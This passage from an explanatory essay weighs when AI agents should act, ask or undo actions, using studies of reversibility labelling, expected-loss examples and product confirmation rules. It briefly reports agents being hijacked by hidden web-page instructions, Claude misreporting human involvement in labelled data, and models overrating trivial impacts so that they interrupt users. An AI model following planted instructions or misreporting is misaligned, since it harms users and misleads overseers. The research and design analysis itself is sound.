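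The 90.5% agreement on roll-back effects is more doubtful. Apple's MM1.5, one of the models tested, matched 98.33% of the roll-back labels using a prompt with which it couldn't give usable answers about reversibility. This suggests that one roll-back label was nearly always correct. If two annotators each picked that label 95% of the time without looking at the recordings, they would agree on about 90% of them. The 90.5% is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on what remains after someone cancels a meeting with 40 guests.

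Four of the five answers on reversibility describe an action that someone can undo in at least some circumstances, so the low figure may include disagreements over whether leaving a search page takes one step or several. The annotators didn't necessarily disagree nearly half the time about whether an action could be undone. But a rule that treated "instantly reversible" and "several steps" differently would depend on a distinction these annotators couldn't apply consistently.

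### Tests of models

Zhang and colleagues also asked five models to label the recordings. The best score for reversibility was 67.13%, from Ferret-UI, an Apple model trained to understand screens. The best score for overall impact was 58.37%, from a version of GPT-4 that could see the screenshots. Its prompt included the full list of categories, some worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Without these, it scored 25.84%, lower than the 49.3% it would have scored by answering "moderate" every time.

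The models often overestimated small impacts. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty. An agent that often made this mistake would interrupt its user for no reason. The reversibility scores are hard to interpret because a model can lose points for disagreeing with a label that the annotators disagreed about.

These models are now several generations old. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test using 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Trained annotators labelled an action safe if its effects were trivial and users could undo them at once. They labelled it low-risk if its consequences were minor, reversible and limited to the user, and high-risk if it had "significant or irreversible consequences" that might affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks.

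Leading models at the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3, chose the right label in less than 60% of cases. They also recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions, and often labelled consequential actions safe or low-risk.

The difference may come partly from the labels. Zhang's annotators said how comfortable they would be with an agent acting alone, whereas Zheng and colleagues' annotators judged consequences. The second group could also carry out an action when unsure and revise the label after seeing what happened. A model that has to decide from the page beforehand doesn't have that information.

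Training a small open model on the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. The trained model still missed about one in four high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues consider missing even one in 20 unacceptable for payments and legal commitments.

A more recent system takes the judgement away from the model. For each tool an agent can use, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, had a person write down which other action would undo it and how much that undo would lose. An exact undo gets a score between 0 and 1 based on the writer's confidence in it. A compensating action gets

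score = confidence × (1 − loss)

If the writer is fully confident that a cancellation works and assigns its fee a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The system blocks anything below 0.8, so raising the loss to 0.25 would block the action. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The writer sets the loss for each class of cost in advance, so a $10 fee and a $300 fee get the same loss unless they are in different classes.

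Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service tasks with six models. In the airline tasks, it improved the average task score for four of the six models, and for all six it did better than a check by a second model. Across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, it improved only 8 of 18 results. In retail, it lowered the score of gpt-oss-120B, a stronger model, from 0.455 to 0.213.

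These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, so they don't show how often the system correctly judged whether an action could be undone. The version tested also refused a blocked action outright, where a real service might have asked the customer. None of the three studies measures how accurately a leading model from 2026 judges reversibility. Newer models may well be better at it, but users who believe this are inferring it from general progress.

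### Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents a much larger set of labels, based on a sample of 998,481 real tool calls made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single request from an agent to other software, such as opening a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

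The post's only example is an email to a customer, and the exact definition is in a separate appendix. A hotel booking with a 50% cancellation fee might be part of the 0.8% if the label covers actions that leave a serious loss, but not if it covers only actions with no possible remedy.

Claude applied the labels, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying data to check them. Where staff could compare the labels with internal data, they found that Claude often reported human involvement when there was none. The post doesn't say whether Claude made similar mistakes about irreversibility.

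Claude could see the conversation leading up to a call, but Anthropic couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same task. The data therefore can't show whether an agent later undid an action, or whether anyone noticed a mistake in time. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effects.

The percentage also depends on how many harmless calls surround each risky one. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files. Suppose an agent makes 199 such calls while preparing a report and then emails it to a customer. Only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but it takes an irreversible action for every report it prepares. At 0.8%, an agent that makes 125 calls per task would average one irreversible action per task.

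So the figure is good evidence that most of what agents did through this API in late 2025 and early 2026 was routine. It isn't an estimate of how often a personal agent that shops and answers email will do something its user can't undo.

### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scale labels tools before anyone uses them. Each class comes with a suggested policy.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
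|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
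| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act without explicit authorisation |

With AI assistance, researchers drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. The R4 count doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 0.8% figure, because an agent may use a file-reading tool hundreds of times for each email it sends.

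Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels, rating 148 tools and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. He supplied the first nine ratings himself, one of them after an AI recommendation, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and were lower in six.

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
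| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The labels might match more than 51% of the time in a typical set of tools, because the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2. If the match rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match. The disagreements are mostly in the middle of the scale, where the ratings matched for only 17 of 80 tools, compared with 58 of the 68 at the two ends. The middle classes include most of the actions for which nominal and practical reversibility differ.

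Waghmare and Sufi say that this was not an independent check. A coauthor did the review, and AI helped produce both sets of labels, so the two could share mistakes. At least one of the AI's suggestions was plainly wrong. It proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, even though the tool has an option that makes it write to a file.

### How notifications change a label

Suppose an agent assigns a task to the wrong colleague in a project tracker, and the tracker emails that colleague. The agent can remove the assignment and leave the tracker exactly as it was. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications and judge only the change itself, which would put this action in R1.

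A reviewer who counts the email could reasonably choose R2, because someone has to tell the colleague to ignore it, or R4, because nobody can make the colleague forget it. The class definitions support counting the email, since R1 requires that no outsider has observed the change. The reviewer and the person who wrote the draft label can therefore agree on everything that happened and still choose labels three classes apart.

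Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, the review moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. Attention to outside observers could produce that pattern, but Waghmare and Sufi also attribute it to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. They don't measure how much each cause contributed.

Some disagreements have no practical effect. By default, an agent asks about R2, R3 and R4 tools alike, so moving a tool from R3 to R4 doesn't change whether it asks. The review did change whether the agent would ask about 38 of the 148 tools, and 30 of those had been in R1. Whether a notification counts could therefore matter more than any distinction among the top three classes.

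MCP lets the companies that make tools attach hints to them, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into reversibility classes for 481 tools, and 363 matched their own draft labels. None of the 13 tools they had labeled R2 matched, because the hints can't show that an action can be compensated for. An agent that relied on the hints would have failed to ask for approval for 20 tools where the draft labels required it, and asked for 41 where they didn't.

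### Whether the labels reduce the number of questions

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi counted the points where different rules would have paused Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2,158 recorded runs of existing agent tests. Of these runs, 949 included hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and the other 1,209 involved no attack.

| Rule | Pauses in the 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
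|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before anything that writes or changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Five classes, with a guard against leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

Using the five classes led to slightly more pauses than asking before every write. In each of the 1,112 ordinary runs on airline, retail and telecom tasks, the two rules produced the same number of pauses, probably because nearly every change a customer service agent makes, such as rebooking a flight, is at least R2.

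Reversibility also explains little of the better result against attacks. The five classes caught 11 more actions than the simple rule only because the researchers treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read. When they treated these visits as ordinary reading, the five classes caught 18 actions, the same as the simple rule. The 29 actions also cover only the successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, out of 47 successful attacks.

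A replay can't show what would have happened after a pause. For example, a user who refused one action might have prevented the next three questions. The tests also used their own tools, which the researchers had to match to classes by judgement. Still, the results don't support the idea that a finer scale of reversibility would spare users many questions.

### Recording facts instead of a verdict

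The word "irreversible" also means different things in different schemes. For Yang and colleagues, an agent can counterbalance a mistaken notification with a second message. Zheng and colleagues put sending an email in the same high-risk class as booking a test drive, which many dealers will cancel after a phone call.

Zhai and colleagues also define an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is "prohibitive". This brings their definition closer to practical reversibility, but makes the label depend on who is paying. The $135 restocking fee on an opened camera might be prohibitive for a student but not for a photography business.

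Both could still agree on facts such as the shop's deadline, its fee and who learns about the mistake. An agent could record facts like these and leave each user to decide what is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar. For an action that takes several steps to reverse within a time limit, a user might let the agent proceed if nobody else is affected, but take over if the action could change what other people think of the user.

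None of these studies tests whether people agree more readily on such facts, and some of the evidence suggests they agree less. How many steps an undo takes is a factual question, but the annotators agreed on it only 55.5% of the time. They agreed much more often on whether an agent should act alone. This may be because they worked from screenshots, which often don't show a time limit or a returns policy. Looking up the shop's terms can settle a disagreement about a fee, but not about whether the fee makes a purchase irreversible.

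Some facts will stay uncertain, such as how many people have seen a public post, and others will go out of date when a company changes its terms. A record should include each fact's source and the date someone last checked it. An entry can also be "unknown", which is more useful than a confident label based on a guess.

For the tool that closes a browser, the draft label was R3 and the reviewer chose R4. In the closed-tab tests described earlier, recovery depended on the browser and the type of editor, which a single label leaves out. An agent about to close a half-written post needs those details more than it needs to know which label is right.

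## Changing an action so that less is left to undo

When an agent shouldn't simply go ahead with an action, it can often change the action instead of asking, so that a mistake is easier to notice or undo. For example, it can leave an email as a draft or book a room that the user can cancel. In the expected-loss formula, such changes raise the chance that someone undoes a mistake in time (*d*), or they lower the loss that remains after someone undoes it (*r*) or the loss if nobody does (*L*). They also have drawbacks, which affect the user even when the agent was right.

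| Change | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a draft | *L* | The user has to finish the job |
| Schedule the message and tell the user | *d* | Delay, and a notice to read |
| Hold a fare instead of buying | *r* and *L* | The fare, if nobody confirms in time |
| Choose a seller with free returns | *r*, for the buyer | Perhaps a higher price, and the seller's postage |
| Save a copy before editing | *r*, and *d* if there was no other undo | Storage, and a second copy of private data |
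| Try one item before a thousand | *L* | A pause to check the result |
| Remind the user before a deadline | *d* | The user's attention |

### Drafts and scheduled messages

A wrong draft that nobody notices does almost no harm. Yang and colleagues class clearing a draft as fully reversible. A draft also shows the user the actual recipient and text, which a question such as "Shall I send it?" may leave out. But the user has to open the draft and press Send, and a job application that is still a draft after the deadline is useless. The agent should save the draft in the mail service, because text in an open browser tab may be lost in a restart.

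A scheduled message goes out unless the user stops it. In the earlier example of a routine scheduling email, the agent needn't ask first as long as the user would catch at least 43% of the wrong emails before they go out. A notice and an hour's delay might be enough for that, even when the user is in a meeting.

For the €500 email, catching half of the mistakes would still leave an average loss of €2.50 per email, compared with about €1.47 if the agent asked. If the user doesn't see the agent's message, the email also still goes out after a notice, but not after a question. Some emails can't be delayed either, because a message like "I'm running ten minutes late" is useless an hour later.

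### Fare holds and free returns

A fare hold expires if nobody confirms it, and the user owes nothing. This protects a user who doesn't notice the agent's mistake, but a user who forgets to confirm a correct booking loses it.

Suppose a ticket costs $310 and the user can cancel it within 24 hours. The agent picks the wrong flight one time in 20, and the user has a 70% chance of reading its message in that time. If the agent buys the ticket, the average loss from mistakes the user doesn't catch is 0.05 × 0.3 × $310 = $4.65. If it instead holds the fare for 24 hours and the price then rises to $365, the average loss from correct bookings the user doesn't confirm is 0.95 × 0.3 × $55, or about $15.70. With these figures, the hold is better only if the chance of that price rise is below about 30%.

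Free returns can be worth little as protection against an agent's mistakes. Return postage for the €120 jacket was €8. If the agent orders the wrong jacket one time in 20 and the user returns 80% of those, free postage saves an average of €0.32 per order, so the agent shouldn't accept a much higher price for the jacket to get free returns. A user who returns three jackets in ten because they don't fit would save an average of €2.40 per order. Free returns don't lower the remaining cost if it includes everyone's losses, because the shop still has to pay the carrier.

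### Saved copies and trial runs

An agent that saves a copy of a file before overwriting it can often restore the original. Copying a report creates almost no extra work, but a copy of a customer database is another place from which private data can leak, so somebody has to protect it and eventually delete it. The copy should also be stored where the agent's command can't reach it, unlike the snapshots that Grigorev lost along with his database.

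A trial run limits the damage when the agent has misunderstood the whole task. Suppose an agent has to sort 1,000 receipts into tax categories, with a 2% chance that it has misread the categories. Correcting each receipt would take €0.50 of the user's time, so sorting them all at once has an expected loss of €10. If the agent sorts one receipt first, and checking it would reveal the misreading nine times in ten, the expected loss falls to about €1.

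Testing one receipt will probably miss a mistake that affects only unusual items. If the agent mishandles foreign currencies and one receipt in 50 is foreign, a single random receipt has a 2% chance of revealing the mistake. A random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance, but picking one receipt of each kind would work better. With emails, even a trial run reaches a real person, so the agent should send the first one to the user.

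### Reminders before a deadline

A reminder is most useful just before undoing an action becomes more expensive. In the earlier example of a $600 hotel booking, a mistake cost $150 on average. A reminder two days before the free cancellation period ends might raise the chance of a free cancellation from 60% to 85%, leaving a 10% chance of getting half the money back and a 5% chance of losing it all. The average cost of a mistake would then fall to $60. If the agent books the wrong hotel one time in 20, the reminder would save an average of $4.50 per booking.

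A reminder that free cancellation is about to end helps only if the user reads it. A user who gets 50 reminders a week will probably start to ignore them, so the agent should send them only for bookings where cancelling in time would save a lot of money. Each reminder should state the hotel, city and dates, because a user who reads only "Free cancellation ends tomorrow" won't notice that the hotel is in the wrong city unless they open the booking.

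If the user doesn't reply, the agent also can't tell whether they are happy with the hotel or haven't seen the message. If it cancels whenever it gets no reply, it will sometimes cancel a room the user wanted. The user can decide in advance whether they would rather risk that or risk keeping a room they don't want.

### Paying extra for a refundable room

A hotel offers the same room for €100 without a refund or €112 with free cancellation. The extra €12 helps only if the user needs to cancel and does so in time. If the chance of that is *p* and the hotel refunds the full €112, the refundable rate costs an average of €112 × (1 − *p*). The two rates break even when *p* is 12/112, or about 10.7%. If the hotel keeps the extra €12 and refunds only €100, they break even at 12%.

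| Chance of a needed and timely cancellation | Non-refundable room | Refundable, €112 returned | Refundable, €100 returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100 | €106.40 | €107 |
| 12% | €100 | €98.56 | €100 |
| 20% | €100 | €89.60 | €92 |

An agent's own mistakes rarely justify the higher price. If it books the wrong room one time in 20 and the user catches 80% of those mistakes in time, *p* is only 4%. Asking before booking the cheaper room is better, because a question costs €0.08 and prevents an average loss of €3.50 if the user catches 70% of mistakes when asked.

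The refundable room becomes more attractive when the user's plans are uncertain. If there is also a 10% chance that the trip falls through, the user will need to cancel about 15% of the time. If they cancel in time in 80% of those cases, *p* is 12%, and the refundable room is slightly cheaper on average if the hotel returns the full price. If they cancel in time in only 60%, *p* is 9% and the non-refundable room is cheaper. A reminder could therefore make the refundable room worth buying. Asking beforehand wouldn't help with this risk, because the user doesn't yet know whether the trip will fall through.

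These figures leave out what the hotel may lose. An agent could reserve three refundable rooms while the user decides, then cancel two for free, perhaps too late for the hotel to resell them. If many agents did this, hotels would have good reason to charge more for refundable rooms or shorten the free cancellation period.

### Leaving the hardest steps until last

An agent can also reduce what is left to undo by changing the order of its work. For example, an agent organising a dinner for 20 people can compare restaurants and draft the invitation before it contacts anyone. If the user changes the date at that point, nobody needs a correction.

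Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring irreversible steps in this way. Their theory covers cases where users change their instructions while an agent is working. They measure a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If three of an agent's 12 tools send messages or make payments, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75.

The formula (1 − ratio) × *n* estimates the minimum number of an agent's *n* actions that will be hard or impossible to undo, on average. It assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often, which it may not do. An agent with a ratio of 0.75 that reads 50 web pages and sends one email takes one such action, while the formula gives a minimum of about 13. The ratio therefore describes a set of tools better than it describes a particular job.

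Zhai and colleagues also tested ways for an agent to respond when its instructions change. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and is hard or impossible to undo exactly. The agent reverses or compensates for that action and later ones where it can, then makes a new plan. They compared this method with other responses in 1,008 runs of simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks. Each change conflicted with an action that the agent had already taken and could compensate for. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

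| Response to the change | Average quality | Finished steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it from now on, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting, and the small difference in quality could easily be due to chance. Going back took 0.78 undo actions per run, compared with 3.44 for restarting. In real use, some of those extra actions would be cancellations and apologies to other people. When the user only added a requirement, undoing nothing worked just as well (it scored 3.63, against 3.60 for going back).

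No repair brought an agent's score up to that of the agent that knew about the change from the start. This supports waiting before a hard-to-undo step if the user is likely to learn something soon that could change the request. But the tools were simulated, so the scores don't measure how a restaurant or 20 guests would react to a correction.

### Research on agents that undo their own work

Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state or reverses its effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

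The count of 27 is rough. In a check, two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as covering rollback. The count also combines correcting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and Ding and colleagues say the last is rarer than the total suggests. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so a few missed papers are unlikely to explain the low number. However, the survey covers research up to June 2026 and has little on commercial products, some of which have working undo features.

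Before a rollback, Yang and colleagues' system shows the user which steps it would reverse and marks the effects it can't compensate for. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for a rollback. Two ordinary agents failed in all of their such trials, 3 for one and 5 for the other, because they had no command for restoring anything.

People seem to use such a control when they can see it. Yang and colleagues asked 37 people to supervise an agent through this system and through a chat window. Eleven people used rollback at least once with the system, compared with two with the chat window. Most of these rollbacks came in tasks where participants hadn't been asked to use it. The participants were watching recorded runs, so the study shows demand for an undo but doesn't test whether it would have worked.

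Kang and colleagues' system works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before giving approval. An agent using this approach could ask, "Shall I book this room? If it's wrong, I can cancel it for free until 16 March."

### What people want from a repair

Several repairs may be possible, and they can leave different people worse off. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which repairs people prefer in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew up eight criteria: how thorough, focused, fast and likely to work a plan is, and whether it prevents a repeat, avoids new harm, informs the people affected and respects the user's choice.

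The researchers then collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to favour quick, targeted repairs over thorough ones, but their preferences varied with the setting. For example, they gave more weight to communication and the user's choice in cases involving mental health support.

Two people judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had asked a language model for situations with no single best repair, so people might agree more about everyday mistakes. Even so, an agent that has learned what most people prefer could easily choose a repair that its own user would reject.

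Li and colleagues tested whether these judgements could improve an agent's repairs. They built 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop where an agent had already exposed data, damaged files or caused other harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task. Either GPT-4.1, using the eight criteria, or a small model trained on the human judgements chose one of the plans. Claude then carried it out, and people compared the results with Claude's results without this process.

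| Method | Rating gain over Claude alone | Estimated chance that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the eight criteria | 75 points | 61% |
| Model trained on human judgements | 120 points | 67% |

Some of the gain may come from having a written plan, which Claude alone didn't receive. The difference between the two ways of choosing is smaller, at 45 points, which implies that people would prefer the trained model's choice about 56% of the time. The ratings measure which repair people liked better, not how much harm remained. The researchers also told the agents that something had gone wrong, whereas a real agent would first have to notice.

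### Repairs that add to the harm

An agent may retry an action that has already succeeded. If a shop's server doesn't reply after the agent places an order, the order may still have gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that retrying blindly can create a duplicate, so the agent should check the order history first.

Restoring an earlier state can cause the same problem. An agent that returns to a checkpoint saved before it sent an email may send the email again, unless it keeps a separate record of what it has sent. Planarian, a system the paper describes, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs it during a rollback. This works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds.

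*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's information doesn't undo the effects of its earlier actions, and that notes it keeps after a rollback may be out of date. For example, if the rollback removes a calendar entry, the notes may still list the meeting as booked. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. This helps with files and programs on the agent's own machine, but it can't restore a client's inbox.

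A system can also mistake an action with no known undo for a harmless one. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each tool call and, after an error, looks for an action that compensates for it. If it finds none, it assumes the tool had no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that reads a web page, but it would be a serious mistake for one that sends email with no specified compensating action. Telling the user that there is no known undo would be safer.

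Sometimes trying to undo a mistake draws attention to it. Suppose the fee proposal is unread in the wrong client's inbox. A second email with the subject "Please delete my previous message" could easily make the client open the proposal, which they might otherwise have ignored after seeing another company's name in the subject line. But staying silent isn't always acceptable. If a misdirected email contains someone's medical details, that person has an interest in knowing, and the user may have a legal duty to report the mistake.

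### When the user should choose the repair

An agent can usually make a repair without asking if the repair is exact, private and free, such as restoring a file that nobody else has changed. If the repair involves contacting other people, costs money or would itself be hard to undo, the user should normally decide whether to make it. For example, the user may want to keep a wrongly booked hotel room if every other hotel is full.

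Urgent cases may need a quick first step. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent first deletes the message, then checks that only the accounting team still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the error to the people concerned.

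The agent should delete the message and close access without waiting for a user who is in a meeting, because more colleagues may open the file every minute. It can wait a little longer to send the explanation, since the user may know that one of the employees in the spreadsheet should hear what happened in person, or that the company's privacy officer has to approve the wording.

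## Choosing the rule for when an agent asks

A company that builds an AI agent has to decide when the agent will stop and ask, and most products leave some of that decision to the user. The company can choose from four simple rules. Products usually combine them, but looking at each rule separately makes it easier to see what it contributes.

### The case for each rule

An agent that follows the *undo rule* acts without asking whenever there is a way to undo the action, such as a trash folder or a returns policy, so the test is nominal reversibility. A developer can look up each service's undo once, and the agent then doesn't have to judge how much a mistake would matter. The rule works well when a programmer is watching an agent edit files that Git tracks, because Git can restore the files almost exactly and the programmer is already looking at the screen.

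Under the *cost rule*, the agent asks when the expected loss from an action passes a limit. The formula introduced earlier gives the expected loss, which includes any loss that remains after an undo and the chance that nobody undoes the action in time. If a question costs the user €0.08 and catches 70% of mistakes, the limit is €0.08 / 0.7, or about €0.11. Of the four rules, only this one can treat the same email differently depending on whether the user is at their desk or asleep. But somebody has to supply the estimates, and the models researchers have tested often misjudged an action's consequences.

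Under the *list rule*, the agent always asks before certain kinds of action, such as buying, sending and deleting. Ordinary software can enforce this. For example, a program between the agent and the mail service can hold every outgoing message until the user approves it. The agent therefore can't bypass the user, even if it misjudges the risk or follows a hidden instruction on a web page. The drawback is that the user also has to approve trivial actions, such as buying a €2 bus ticket.

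Under the *pre-approval rule*, the user sets limits beforehand and the agent acts freely within them. This suits work that continues overnight and, unlike the other rules, can cap the total loss from many actions. In the UK pizza test described earlier, the agent had a maximum spend per transaction and per month, according to Media Drum World. If those limits were £20 and £60, an agent that got every order wrong could waste at most £60 a month.

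### Six actions under the four rules

Suppose the user is in a meeting while the agent works. The agent has to email a client from a Gmail account with a 10-second undo window, announce an event on the user's public social media account, order a €120 jacket, book a €100 non-refundable room, and archive an email and empty the trash in a personal Gmail account. The user has already approved archiving, email to colleagues, and any order up to €150.

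The expected losses for the email, jacket, room and archiving come from the earlier examples. Those for the announcement and the trash are based on the assumptions that one announcement in 50 contains a mistake that does €20 of harm even after a correction, and that one time in 50 the trash holds something the user would pay €25 to get back.

| Action | Undo rule | Cost rule (limit €0.11) | List rule | Pre-approval rule |
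|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | Act | Act (€0.01) | Act | Act |
| Email a client | Act | Ask (€4.90) | Ask | Ask |
| Post publicly | Act | Ask (€0.40) | Ask | Ask |
| Buy a returnable jacket | Act | Ask (€1.52) | Ask | Act |
| Book a non-refundable room | Ask | Ask (€5.00) | Ask | Act |
| Empty the trash | Ask | Ask (€0.50) | Ask | Ask |

All four rules let the agent archive the email and require it to ask before emptying the trash. The undo rule does badly on the email to the client. An agent following it would send the email without asking because Gmail has an Undo button, but would ask about the room because the hotel gives no refunds. The only person who could press Undo is in a meeting, so the expected losses are almost the same, at €4.90 for the email and €5 for the room.

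The pre-approval rule does badly on the room. A €150 limit prevents very expensive mistakes, but it treats a room the user can't cancel the same as a jacket they can return. The user could also require bookings to be refundable, but people setting such limits tend to think about the price first and may forget the refund terms.

The cost rule and the list rule give the same answers for all six actions, but the estimates can change the answer when the details are different. In the earlier examples of a €2 bus ticket and a routine scheduling email sent while the user is at their desk, the agent can act without asking under the cost rule but must ask under the list rule.

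The list rule can also allow too much. Archiving isn't on the list, so the agent doesn't have to ask before it archives something like the earlier bill with a €30 late fee. The cost rule can make it ask in such a case.

Under the cost rule, whether the agent asks also depends on how much the user dislikes questions. For someone who would pay €1.40 to avoid an interruption, the limit rises to €2. The agent would then post the announcement, buy the jacket and empty the trash without asking, but still ask about the email and the room.

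### How OpenAI first handled a pair of shoes

OpenAI faced this choice in January 2025, when it released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for people. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI rated actions by their possible harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. In one example, buying shoes, the worst result it mentioned was that the wrong pair could inconvenience and frustrate the user. Most shops also take shoes back. OpenAI still decided that Operator needed safeguards before completing a purchase, including an explicit confirmation.

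OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the kinds of action on its list partly by how easy they are to reverse. Once purchases were on the list, it covered every purchase, even one with a good returns policy.

OpenAI also tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and people could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two cases where the model removed labels from many emails at once.

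An agent that asks only before buying, sending or deleting would ask about the email and the food order. It would probably not ask about the labels or the reminder, although a wrong medication date is the mistake most likely to injure someone. The undo rule would miss the reminder too, because anyone can correct its date in seconds. But that helps only if someone notices the error before the patient misses a dose.

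According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, on average. That figure measures whether the agent asked, not whether a user would have noticed the mistake. If users caught 70% of mistakes when asked, an agent that asked 92% of the time would prevent about 64% of them.

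Besides asking the user questions, Operator stopped work on some sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. This safeguard makes it more likely that someone will see a mistake as it happens, but a user who has to keep watching the agent could often do the job themselves in the same time.

### What current products do

OpenAI now gives developers who build agents with its models a list with three levels.

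| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Deleting data; sending or posting something for the user; confirming a payment; changing sharing settings; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing |
| Explicit permission in the original request is enough | Moving or renaming files; uploading files; logging in to a site the user named; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

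The levels don't follow reversibility closely. The agent always has to ask before changing notifications, even though a user can turn most of them back on in seconds. Uploading a file may give outsiders a copy that nobody can take back, but the agent can do it without asking if the original request gave permission. The list also seems to reflect other concerns, such as account security and whether the agent is representing the user to someone else.

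For actions not on the list, OpenAI's main guide tells developers to keep users in control of "other actions that are hard to reverse", but leaves each developer to decide which actions qualify. *Computer use*, an earlier edition of the guide, advised pausing when the next action "would create external risk". Neither phrase clearly covers the wrong medication reminder, because the reminder is easy to change and stays in the user's account.

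Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can put an app on an "Always allow" list so that Codex can use it without asking for access again. OpenAI warns that Codex may still ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. This combines pre-approval with the list rule, because permission to use a mail program doesn't necessarily include permission to send mail from it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action Claude can take. A user can let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it invites anyone. These settings work for the kinds of action a user can foresee, but someone who allows Claude to edit their calendar may not be thinking of an event with 40 guests.

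In December 2025, Google announced a list of cases in which the agent in its Chrome browser would check with the user. Before completing a purchase or sending a message, the agent would ask for permission or have the user take the last step. It would also ask before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information.

Meta's Muse always asks before a purchase. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that users can let it proceed with other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Meta also writes that Muse waits for approval before sending an email, so it isn't clear whether users can give it standing permission to send email. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse completes more "low-risk" tasks without approval.

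Meta's rule on purchases applies even when a return would be unusually easy. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), eligible purchases through Link, a checkout service from the payment company Stripe, come with free returns and a return guarantee. The undo rule would exempt these purchases first, but the user would still have to notice the mistake, pack the parcel and wait for the refund.

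OpenAI, Google and Meta have all chosen the list rule for purchases and messages, with some pre-approval for less serious actions. Their choice isn't strong evidence that the list rule is best for users, because a company also has to think about its reputation, its liability and what its software can enforce. An extra question also inconveniences the user much more than the company.

### When people stop reading the questions

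The most common objection to asking is that people who get too many questions approve them without reading. The questions then still take up the user's time, but the user catches fewer mistakes.

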